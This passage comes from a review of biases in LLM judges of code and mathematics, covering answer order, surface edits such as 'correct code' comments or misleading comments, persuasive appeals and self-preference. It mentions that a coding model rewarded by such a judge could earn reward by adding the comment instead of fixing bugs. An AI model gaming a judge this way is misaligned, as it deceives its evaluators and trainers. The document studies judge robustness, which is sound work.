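| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57% | 0.30 | 66% | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.88 |

Llama 4 Scout seemed almost as consistent as GPT-4 when judging chatbot answers, but it picked the second answer nearly every time when judging software designs in DevBench. A judge that does well in a check on general questions may therefore still be unreliable on software work. DevBench doesn't show how order affects verdicts on whether code runs, because it covers the quality of designs and has no tests to establish which verdicts are correct.

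A newer judge's preference for the first or second text reversed even more sharply between tasks. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When its verdict depended on the order, it favored the first text 97% of the time on readability and 3% of the time on essays. Neither study isolates the cause, because the question, the prompt and the material all changed between benchmarks.

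Shi and colleagues found that consistency rises with the gap in quality between the two answers. But they estimated that gap from the judges' own verdicts, counting each changed verdict as half a win for both sides:

*win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × ties and changed verdicts) ÷ number of pairs*

The quality gap is the distance between this rate and 50%. It can't exceed half the position consistency, so it must be zero if every verdict changes when the order is swapped. Part of the relationship between the gap and position consistency therefore follows from the formula.

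Brocai and Becker avoided this by using human ratings to measure the gap. On the quarter of readability pairs that people rated closest, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict 66% of the time, compared with 96% on the quarter rated furthest apart. For essays, the figures were 62% and 84%. They argue that changed verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking of many texts, since either verdict is nearly right. This argument doesn't apply when one program is correct and the other is incorrect, however similar they look.

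### What happens with developers' own choices

The coding benchmarks covered so far mostly pair a program that passes its tests with one that fails. Mittal, Shar and colleagues, in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, instead asked whether judges could predict which answer a developer had chosen. They used about 500 examples from each of three settings:

- code completion: an editor extension offers two ways to fill in code at the cursor, and the developer inserts one
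- chat: the developer asks a coding question and picks the better of two replies
- code editing: the developer highlights some code, describes a change and picks one of two edits

The completion data include only cases where the developer took the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without looking at the second. Developers also disagree with each other. On 30 examples from each setting, the majority view of other annotators matched the original user's choice 83% of the time for completion, 70% for chat and 67% for editing.

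Mittal and colleagues showed 13 judges each pair of answers in both orders and reported two accuracies, one for only the pairs where the verdict stayed the same and one for all pairs. The second appears from the numbers to count a changed verdict as wrong, which would make it order-consistent accuracy. The two accuracies differed by roughly 8 to 25 points for general-purpose models (except Llama 3.1 70B in chat, at 39 points) and by 10 to 45 points for models tuned as judges.

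The table shows, in order, how often each judge was right twice, changed its verdict or was wrong twice. We worked out these percentages from the share of stable verdicts, which is the second accuracy divided by the first. "Wrong" means the judge disagreed with the developer, and the percentage of changed verdicts may include a few invalid replies.

| Judge | Completion | Chat | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
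| GPT-5 | 54 / 14 / 32 | 52 / 17 / 31 | 41 / 24 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 18 / 26 | 52 / 19 / 29 | 39 / 28 / 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 / 38 / 21 | 45 / 30 / 24 | 29 / 45 / 26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 / 25 / 28 | 28 / 58 / 14 | 32 / 39 / 30 |
| Selene 1 (tuned as a judge) | 46 / 26 / 28 | 24 / 64 / 12 | 30 / 44 / 26 |

Mittal and colleagues' conclusion that much of the error comes from sensitivity to order holds for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed with the developer in both orders more often than they changed their verdicts. On edits, even the verdicts that stayed the same in both orders matched developers' choices no more than about 56% of the time for any LLM judge, so removing the order effect would still leave the judges close to guessing. Short context windows may cause some of the tuned judges' instability, since long prompts had to be cut to fit and accuracy fell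 when they were.

The two reward models in the study had no gap. They score each answer separately and the higher score wins, so swapping the answers changes nothing.

A reward model's verdict doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but it can still be wrong. On completions, the better reward model, GRM-Gemma-2B, agreed with developers 60.8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them in both orders 55.6% of the time. This comparison is unfair to Claude, which gets no credit when its verdict changes with the order, whereas a reward model gets about half of its close calls right by chance. Averaged over both orders, Claude's accuracy is about 65%.

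LLM judges that score each answer separately also avoid the effect of answer order, but they often give tied scores. The order of the score options can still affect their scores, so *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes showing each option equally often in each position.

### What judges value in code

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues listed features, such as clarity and error handling, from GPT-4o's suggestions and three engineers' comments. GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair had more of each feature. The researchers used these marks to fit one statistical model of the developers' choices and one of each judge's choices, then compared the feature weights.

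For completions, judges put too much weight on whether the code matched the expected logic and too little on whether it was explicit and clear. With GPT-5 as the judge, better logic raised an answer's odds of being chosen about 1.8 times as much as it did with developers. In one example, two completions calculated how long a stock price had stayed at or below its current level. The developer chose the one that stated the first day's value explicitly, while five of the eight judges with stable verdicts preferred the shorter one.

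In chat, judges gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code and less to detail specific to the developer's problem. For edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave clarity less weight than developers did, but Skywork Critic, a judge-tuned model, gave it more. These differences in preference are not necessarily mistakes. A judge that gives more weight than developers do to whether a completion works might agree better with unit tests.

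### Mathematics

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 report how often swapping the order of two answers changes verdicts on mathematics. Norman and colleagues' flip rates for 2026 models combine mathematics with other subjects. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tests judges on pairs of olympiad-style solutions in both orders, but it focuses on how well fine-tuned judges evaluate newer models' answers.

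The most useful figures come from *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which reports order-consistent accuracy on three sets of mathematics pairs. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer. PPE uses answers from weaker models such as Llama 3 8B, while JudgeBench and the paper's own ReasoningJudgeBench use answers from GPT-4o.

| Judge | PPE | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
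| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.6 | 44.6 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| o3-mini | 94.6 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| o1 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 90.4 |

Swapping the order of the answers can have changed o1's verdict on at most 5.1% of the PPE pairs, since it was right in both orders on the other 94.9%. For GPT-4o the maximum is 38.8%, but it will have been wrong in both orders on some of those pairs. Order is therefore a minor problem for strong reasoning models on mathematics of this difficulty, and possibly a large one for ordinary models.

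Order can still affect reasoning models in other settings. Some tend to favour the later option when they compare answers by preference, and order changed the accuracy of some judges on CodeJudgeBench by up to 14 points.

### Running both orders

The standard remedy is to judge every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to call the result a tie if the verdicts disagree. This doubles the number of calls, but neither answer benefits from its place in the prompt, and the ties show which pairs the judge couldn't settle.

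Xu and colleagues' figures imply that CompassJudger-7B, a small model tuned for judging, was right in both orders on 172 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, wrong in both on 69, and changed its verdict on 109. If it judged each pair once, in random order, it would be right about 65% of the time. Accepting only verdicts that are the same in both orders raises accuracy to 71% on the 241 pairs that still have a verdict, but leaves nearly a third of all pairs without one.

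The value of that trade-off depends on whether a tie can be the right verdict. A separate study also titled *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) applied the remedy to five judges. On MT-Bench, where people sometimes vote for a tie, the remedy raised agreement with the human votes by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a tie is always wrong because one answer is clearly better, though the other has superficial appeal, and the remedy lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A tie is also wrong when one program works and the other doesn't.

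Soumik also found almost no position bias when the two answers were identical, and concluded that the bias is now negligible. But a judge can recognize identical texts and call a tie, so this result is weak evidence of how it handles different answers of similar quality. After the answers were swapped, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's results on MT-Bench were ties. A prompt that asked for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning cut this to 12.5%, so a better prompt can prevent some disagreements.

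There are other ways to handle a disagreement. Guan and Du pick a winner at random, since a knockout tournament needs one. *Rehearse* (2026) withholds the verdict, which reduced the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) lists order-sensitive pairs separately, because an average would hide them.

Averaging the two verdicts also makes a judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. In the earlier example with a pull of 1, a judge that detects a difference of 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 69% on average. Without the pull, it would pick the better answer 73% of the time. *OSCAR* estimates that for Llama 4 Scout, averaging recovers only 54% of the judge's real sensitivity to quality.

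No version of order swapping helps when the judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders. If it misses a bug or accepts a wrong proof both times, the two verdicts agree and the error looks like a confident judgment.

Training a judge to be consistent has the same limit. Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on pairs shown in both orders, sampling 16 verdicts for each order and rewarding correct ones. The training compared each verdict's reward both with the average for its own order and with the average for all 32, so that the model learned to treat the two orders as one problem. These are the results on JudgeBench, calculated from the reported percentages:

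| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 172 | 199 |
| Verdict changed | 109 | 66 |
| Wrong in both orders | 69 | 85 |

The number of changed verdicts fell by 43, but the number of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by only 27. Consistent errors rose by the other 16, which a swap test would count as an improvement.

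## Do longer or more confident-looking answers get better verdicts?

Confident-looking answers often get better verdicts. When researchers added the comment "correct code" to programs, all six judges in their main test passed more programs, both working and broken. Length has a less predictable effect. Adding an unused function made some judges more lenient and others stricter. The evidence on mathematics is weaker. Persuasive sentences usually change scores by only a few percent. Judges also tend to prefer the solutions of strong models, but writing style may not be the reason.

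### Separating length from other cues

Longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. Ye and colleagues illustrate verbosity bias with two versions of the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. The longer version begins "As we all know, in mathematics", which appeals to common knowledge. A judge that prefers it could be responding to that appeal or to the length. The effect of length is even harder to isolate in legal writing, because a longer answer may cover more of the issues.

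*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, measures the preference for length like this:

*length bias = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter*

A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 20 points. This gap doesn't prove that length itself sways the judge, because the longer answers may also be more detailed. The same paper shows how a benchmark can hide a preference for detail. Judges scored above 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half of them. A judge that merely favors detail will look accurate as long as detailed answers are usually right.

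To find out whether a surface feature such as length causes better verdicts, researchers have to change that feature alone and keep the substance of the answer fixed. This is easy with code, because adding a comment or an unused function doesn't affect what the program outputs.

### Six edits that leave a program's behavior unchanged

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this experiment on 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. They took 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect program per problem. The incorrect programs ran but gave wrong output. After removing all the original comments, Moon and colleagues made six edited versions of each program:

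- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment attributing the code to an expert
- a comment attributing it to a beginner
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- random 24-letter strings in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

The judges saw one program at a time, without tests or a reference solution. They reasoned step by step and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. For four of the judges, the table shows the percentage of correct Java programs each one passed before the slash and the percentage of incorrect ones after it. A perfect judge would score 100 / 0 in every row.

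| Version of the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 / 36.7 | 82.7 / 28.8 | 61.7 / 15.2 | 54.8 / 22.0 |
| "Correct code" | 91.8 / 49.0 | 89.7 / 42.0 | 79.3 / 34.5 | 79.9 / 42.0 |
| Expert author | 87.0 / 41.0 | 82.0 / 28.2 | 63.0 / 15.5 | 52.5 / 17.5 |
| Beginner author | 80.1 / 32.7 | 78.3 / 24.0 | 52.2 / 11.5 | 52.8 / 21.1 |
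| Misleading comments | 59.8 / 21.5 | 64.0 / 29.3 | 43.2 / 13.7 | 25.1 / 14.0 |
| Random variable names | 84.8 / 44.2 | 87.3 / 38.0 | 70.8 / 25.0 | 52.5 / 28.8 |
| Unused function | 81.5 / 41.2 | 85.5 / 31.7 | 65.3 / 21.5 | 50.3 / 27.6 |

Two of the edits, the "correct code" comment and misleading comments, had much larger effects than the rest, moving accuracy by an average of about 16 and 15.3 points respectively across all judges and languages. The "correct code" comment had the larger effect on Claude and the two Llama models, while misleading comments had the larger effect on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. With misleading comments, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. The prompt asked only whether the program did the task, though a person reviewing code might also be suspicious of comments that don't match it. In one example, the judge relied on a comment's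 false description in its reasoning and rejected a working program.

Claims about the author had smaller effects. Attributing the code to a beginner made judges stricter in 95% of comparisons, by an average of 5.6 points. Attributing it to an expert made GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini more lenient in most cases but had no consistent effect on the other judges.

### A lower bar or worse judgment?

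The "correct code" comment mostly changed how readily judges passed a program and had much less effect on how well they told correct programs from incorrect ones. Claude's balanced accuracy on Java fell only from 73.3% to 72.4%, because its pass rate rose by similar amounts for correct programs (about 18 points) and incorrect ones (about 19 points). Balanced accuracy rose for Llama 3.1 70B, from 66.4% to 69.0%, because it had been rejecting nearly half of the correct programs and the comment made it less strict. Misleading comments did more harm, cutting balanced accuracy from 74.9% to 69.2% for GPT-4o and from 66.4% to 55.6% for Llama.

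*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares how ordinary plausible explanations and deliberate attempts at persuasion affect judges that assess answers about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, both shifted verdicts by about the same amount on average. A plausible explanation can therefore help an answer even if it wasn't written to manipulate the judge.

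A comment that makes the judge more lenient does little harm to a comparison if every program carries it, but much more if only some do. Llama 3.1 8B passed 41.0% of incorrect Java programs labeled "correct code", but only 19.7% of correct ones without the label. It also passed labeled incorrect programs more often than unlabeled correct ones in the other four languages. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, a coding model could get more reward by adding the comment than by fixing its bugs.

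Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. Misleading comments moved GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1, and the effect was also larger on Llama 3.1 70B than on the 8B version. But the smaller judges accepted so few correct programs even without the comments that their accuracy on those programs had less room to fall. Measured by the share of correct acceptances lost on Java, the larger model in each family held up better. GPT-4o lost 31% (from 86.5% of correct programs accepted to 59.8%), GPT-4o-mini lost 60% (43.0% to 17.2%), and Llama 3.1 8B lost 82% (19.7% to 3.6%).

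### Longer code

Of the six edits, adding an unused function comes closest to testing length. Moon and colleagues took these functions from correct solutions to other contest problems. In Python, the average program had about 350 characters, and the extra function added about 220. With the function added, GPT-4o accepted fewer correct Python programs (77.7%, down from 84.7%) and fewer incorrect ones (32.8%, down from 36.9%), while Gemini accepted more of both. On Java, GPT-4o rejected more correct programs and accepted more incorrect ones.

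Length alone does not explain the verdicts. Adding the two words "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that Claude passed by 18.6 points, while adding an entire unused function lowered it by 3.5 points.

Adding more functions had a clearer effect in a follow-up test with Gemini and Python. With eight added functions, the average correct program grew from 327 to 1,938 characters. Gemini passed 89.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of incorrect ones, up from 36.5%. Theَ increase may be due to length, or to the added text being competent, working code that made the whole program look more skilled. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can't separate length from apparent complexity. A better control would add the same number of characters in a neutral form, such as blank lines or a license notice.

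Longer variable names had a similar effect on Gemini. Random one-letter names made it stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so up to 48 letters. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge may associate long names with sophistication, even though random strings make code harder for people to read.

These edits are different from the comments in ordinary AI-written code, which helped judges slightly on CodeJudgeBench, probably because they described the code accurately.

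### Why writing test cases did not cure it

A test case should protect a judge from misleading comments, because the program's output doesn't depend on them. Moon and colleagues therefore had Gemini write at least three test cases for each Python problem. Gemini then received its own test cases along with the program and reasoned through what the program would do. The change in verdicts caused by each edit, in percentage points, was as follows:

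| Edit | Correct programs passed: usual prompt | With test cases | Incorrect programs passed: usual prompt | With test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +8.4 | +8.1 | +11.7 | +6.7 |
| Misleading comments | −10.8 | −3.3 | −13.0 | −3.4 |
| Random variable names | +4.7 | +5.7 | +11.7 | +7.4 |
| Unused function | +1.9 | +4.0 | +6.7 | +5.2 |

The test cases protected the judge well against misleading comments, perhaps because working through an input forces it to follow the code itself. They helped less against claims of correctness and random variable names. They also lowered the judge's average accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge accepted slightly fewer incorrect programs but rejected 36.2% of the correct ones, up from 20.3%.

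The main weakness is that nobody ran the tests. Gemini had to predict the expected output and then what the program would print, and a mistake in either could produce a wrong verdict. A comment can still influence both predictions. Running the program would prevent the comment from affecting what it prints, although the expected output could still be wrong.

Moon and colleagues tested only judges from early 2025 or before. The conference version (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) added two code-specialized models, CodeLlama 7B and 34B, which are older still. The 2026 stress tests on CodeJudgeBench found the same sensitivity to misleading comments and variable names. But the size of the effect may be quite different for the best current models, because a judge that can work out what a program does needs comments less.

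### Notes that praise one answer

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the judging prompt but not the programs, using all the pairs from CodeJudgeBench's three tasks. The twelve cues they tested were the order of the answers and eleven kinds of note describing them. Each note described the first answer as having some feature, such as a confident tone, step-by-step reasoning, a well-known model as its author, or the approval of 90% of developers. They then swapped the answers but left the notes in place, so that each note applied once to the correct answer and once to the wrong one.

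Zhao and colleagues' verbosity condition measures how a judge reacts to short descriptions of the answers. It can't show whether the judge prefers long programs, because it didn't make any answer longer. Their overview says the condition attaches a long self-justifying note to the first answer, but the prompt they print only calls the first answer "extended, highly detailed" and the second "concise, to-the-point". The second description also sounds like praise, which could explain why judges moved away from the answer labelled "extended".

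The table gives results for code generation, averaged over both answer orders. "Chose first" is the share of verdicts that favored the first answer, which would be 50% for a perfect judge.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: chose first | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B: chose first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 52.6% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
| Confident tone | 92.1% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 71.6% |
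| Refined version of a draft | 85.1% | 51.9% | 55.6% | 71.1% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77.1% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Preferred by 90% of developers | 55.5% | 52.7% | 42.7% | 68.6% |
| Extended and detailed | 29.1% | 51.2% | 38.7% | 68.9% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could hardly tell which program was correct even without a note, so the note determined most of its verdicts. With the confident-tone note, it was right 92.6% of the time when the correct program came first and 8.4% when it came second. Anyone who tested only the first order would have thought the note made the model an excellent judge. Qwen3-4B was better at telling the programs apart, and the notes changed its choices much less.

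A judge has some reason to take these notes seriously because they come from whoever wrote the judging prompt, whereas the comments in Moon and colleagues' experiment came with the code being judged. A note that one answer is a revision "edited for clarity and correctness" would be useful evidence if it were true. The results are a strong reason to keep model names and descriptions of the answers out of judging prompts, but they don't show how much self-praise in an answer improves its verdict.

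Zhao and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts on two problems. On the hard problem, where the correct program came first, the judge gave that program a probability of 0.012 without the confident-tone note. Adding the note raised this to 0.707 and reversed the verdict. On the easy problem, where the correct program came second, the same note lowered the correct program's probability from 0.977 to 0.594 but did not change the verdict.

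### Consistency, missing verdicts and the GPT results

The notes made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B look more reliable. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same code generation prompt twice without a note, the judge's verdicts matched on 58.6% of items. With the confident-tone note, they matched on 86.1%, though the judge was no more accurate. A judge that chose the first answer at random 92% of the time would agree with itself on about 85% of items (0.92² + 0.08²), so the lean toward the first answer could explain nearly all of that consistency.

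On test generation, the confident-tone note raised the same judge's consistency from 50.4% to 80.6%. Qwen3-4B was more consistent without any note, at 83.6% on code generation, 91.4% on code repair and 70.6% on test generation.

Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44.4% of items, compared with 99.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. It often kept writing until it ran out of space, or began solving the programming problem instead of judging the answers. Zhao and colleagues leave missing verdicts out of the accuracy figures, so Qwen3-4B's 71.5% covers only the items it judged, which may have been easier than the rest. A note could also change which items get a verdict, which would make the rows in the table less comparable.

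The third judge is a GPT model, for which Zhao and colleagues report accuracy only when the correct answer comes first, so it is impossible to tell whether a note improved its judgment or just pushed it towards the first answer. Its accuracy fell most on test generation, from 77.46% without a note to 60.96% when the note described the first answer as having rich formatting and trivia. The introduction to *Bias in the Loop* gives the lower figure as 62.51%, but in the full results that is the accuracy with the note naming a well-known model as the author.

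The GPT results have a more serious problem. In all twelve conditions (no note and each of the eleven notes), GPT's overall accuracy is exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's on code generation, 8.50 points above on code repair and 19.03 points above on test generation. Separate tests of two models would not give the same difference to a hundredth of a point every time. Without an explanation, the GPT figures can't count as independent evidence that the notes affect a stronger judge.

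### Persuasion in mathematical solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive sentences raise the scores of wrong mathematics solutions. They had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition questions. They then added one of seven kinds of appeal, such as a statement that an expert had checked the solution or that 93% of people agreed with it. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5 with and without the appeal.

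The most effective appeal was a claim that the method matched reasoning the judge had approved before. Across the four judges reported in detail, it raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and collection, by an average of 3.55% in those 22. On a typical starting score of 3.6, that is about 0.13 points. The largest increase was 8.0%, for GPT-3.5 on American competition problems.

Hwang and colleagues calculate these averages only from the cases where the score went up, which makes the appeals look more effective than they are. Claiming majority support raised scores by 1.41% on this measure, but across all 24 combinations it lowered them by about 0.7%. Their broader conclusion that every judge is vulnerable is true in the sense that at least one appeal worked on each of them, but GPT-4o gave lower scores in 28 of its 42 combinations of appeal and collection, including all six that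 claimed majority support. It may have treated some appeals as a warning sign.

The judges' leniency toward wrong solutions was a larger problem than their response to persuasion. Even without persuasive appeals, GPT-4o gave wrong solutions average scores of 2.58 to 3.29 out of 5, and GPT-3.5 gave them 3.88 to 4.40. Partial credit can justify some of this, since a solution with one arithmetic slip may be mostly sound.

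Persuasion also worked when a judge compared two solutions, though mainly by breaking ties. Qwen 2.5 14B chose solution A in 36% of comparisons at first and in 42% after the appeal to past judgments. Solution B's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to strengthen the effect, because the judge often used the persuasive language in its justification.

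### Why judges prefer the answers of strong models

A solution can also look confident because of how it is organized and worded. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, had eight open models solve school word problems, multiple-choice algebra questions and hard competition problems. The same models then judged pairs of solutions, in both orders, deciding whether both, only one or neither was correct.

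When exactly one solution was correct, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the correct one. On the competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict 94.6% of the time when Qwen 2.5 14B was correct and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong, but only 14.5% of the time when Gemma was correct and Llama's own solution was wrong. The gap in ability between the two solvers accounted for more than 78% of the variation in judging accuracy across pairs of models.

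Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards better models, and suggest that these models mislead judges by writing more convincingly. Other explanations are possible. Problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and the strong model's mistake is probably a tempting one that the judge would make too. The weak model may also have reached the right answer by luck. A judge that rejected its faulty reasoning would then be marked wrong, because the label depends only on the final answer. The low scores also come from few cases, and the 14.5% is based on 62 verdicts on about 31 problems.

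To test the role of style, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts without doing any mathematics. One set used sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, and the other used word frequencies. They correctly predicted 69% to 76% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The judges answered "both correct" 50% to 55% of the time, so the features added about 20 points over always guessing that verdict.

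This doesn't show that style caused the verdicts. Suppose one model solves 95% of problems and always numbers its steps, while another solves 40% and never numbers them. If their successes are independent, the first model's solution will be the correct one in about 97% of the pairs where only one is correct. A classifier that looked only for numbering could therefore predict about 97% of a perfect judge's verdicts on those pairs, even though the numbering had no influence on them.

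Word frequencies can also indicate which collection a problem comes from, and therefore how likely both solutions are to be correct. Each solution appears in several pairs, so a classifier may be tested on text it was trained on unless the researchers kept all the verdicts on a problem in the same split.

To show that style affects verdicts, researchers have to rewrite the same solution in another style, as Moon and colleagues did with code. A test of length would add correct but unnecessary steps to a solution and check whether the verdict changes. Hwang and colleagues changed the wording around the mathematics, and Stephan and colleagues compared solutions as the models wrote them, so neither study isolates the effect of length.

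The judges' preference for stronger models is useful for ranking models but helps little in choosing individual answers. All the large judges picked the better model's solutions more often than the weaker model's in nearly every pairing. But letting Llama 3.1 70B choose between two solutions to each problem was, on average, only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than always using the better model's solution. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, the average gain was 0.9 points. Having the judge solve each problem too, and taking the majority answer among the three solutions, was on average at least as accurate as letting it choose.

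## Do judges favour their own answers?

Judges often pick their own answers, mainly because the models that do so most tend to be the ones that answer correctly most often. They often pick their own wrong answers too, but most judges are about as likely to pick another model's wrong answer to the same problem. Some large models do favour their own work beyond this, even when asked for yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria.

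### When choosing your own answer is right

Suppose one model solves 90% of a set of problems, another solves 50%, and their successes are independent. Only the stronger model is correct on 45% of the problems, and only the weaker model is correct on 5%. When exactly one answer is correct, a perfect judge would therefore prefer the stronger model's answer 90% of the time. If the stronger model is the judge and picks its own answer that often in these cases, it isn't biased.

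Early studies used open-ended tasks, which made it hard to separate merit from bias. When Claude-v1 favoured its own answers in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, its preferences may simply have differed from the voters'. When the correct answer is known, self-preference can be classed as legitimate if the judge picks its own correct answer over a wrong one, or harmful if it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one.

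### Eleven judges and seven comparison models

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral Small, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (a sample of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short Python tasks with more thorough tests than the original MBPP).

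The judge saw each pair in both orders, without the authors' names, and replied with one letter for the better answer or a tie. Contradictory choices counted as a tie, while one choice and one tie counted as a choice. Chen and colleagues then calculated three figures:

*self-preference = times the judge picks its own answer ÷ all comparisons*

*legitimate self-preference = times it picks its own correct answer ÷ times it picks its own answer*

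*harmful self-preference = times it picks its own wrong answer ÷ times its own answer is wrong and the other is right*

The legitimate and harmful figures use only pairs with exactly one correct answer. For all three, Chen and colleagues calculated a figure against each comparison model and averaged the seven. These are some of the results on MATH500, in percent:

| Judge | Judging accuracy | Self-preference | Legitimate | Harmful |
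|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9 | 12.4 | 76.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 26.5 | 81.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2 | 38.3 | 96.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90.6 | 51.3 | 97.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.4 | 55.2 | 97.3 | 86.2 |

Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges. The correlation between solving and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Better solvers also picked their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82, and a larger share of those picks was correct.

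Part of the link between solving and judging comes from how Chen and colleagues measured it. They calculated judging accuracy only on pairs that include the judge's own answer, so a model that always voted for itself would score higher the more problems it solved. In the example with solving rates of 90% and 50%, it would be 90% accurate without reading either answer. Its harmful self-preference would be 100%, so detecting the bias requires that figure as well.

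### Mostly right about itself, and mostly wrong when it errs

Qwen2.5 72B's figures of 97.3% and 86.2% look contradictory, but they divide by different totals. Consider two imaginary judges, each with 100 pairs in which only one answer is correct:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer correct | 90 | 40 |
| Picks its own correct answer | 87 | 30 |
| Own answer wrong | 10 | 60 |
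| Picks its own wrong answer | 8 | 24 |
| Legitimate self-preference | 87 ÷ 95 = 92% | 30 ÷ 54 = 56% |
| Harmful self-preference | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% |

When the strong model votes for its own answer, that answer is right 92% of the time. When its answer is wrong, though, it still votes for itself 80% of the time. The weak model does so at half that rate, yet it casts three times as many of these harmful votes because its answers are wrong far more often. The strong judge therefore distorts model rankings less overall, but it is a poor choice for catching a strong model's rare mistakes.

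The 86.2% also rests on few cases, because a model as strong as Qwen2.5 72B rarely misses a problem that a weak one solves. It is an equally weighted average over seven comparison models. Qwen2.5 72B's harmful self-preference was 100% against five of them but only 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. Ability doesn't fully explain the differences between judges, since Llama 3.3 70B's rate was less than half of Qwen2.5 72B's. On MBPP+, where the link with ability was weaker, Llama 3.1 8B's rate (65.4%) was slightly above Qwen2.5 72B's (62.7%).

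Chen and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. They had five of the judges write a short chain of reasoning before the verdict, and they tested five reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with matching base models. On MATH500, the short reasoning averaged about 100 to 240 tokens and the long reasoning about 800 to 1,500. The table shows harmful self-preference averaged over the five judges in each group:

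| Benchmark | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code. But the reasoning models judged their own answers, which differed from the ordinary models' answers, so their results don't show how longer reasoning would affect how a model judges the same mistakes. A drop in harmful self-preference could also mean that the judges got better at spotting wrong answers in general, not just their own.

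### Is it the author or the problem?

Harmful self-preference is measured only on problems that the judge itself got wrong, and those are likely to be hard for it to judge as well. A judge that misunderstands a theorem will probably make the same mistake when solving the problem and when comparing two solutions. It may therefore choose its own wrong answer because it believes the answer is correct, or because it is guessing, rather than because it wrote the answer.

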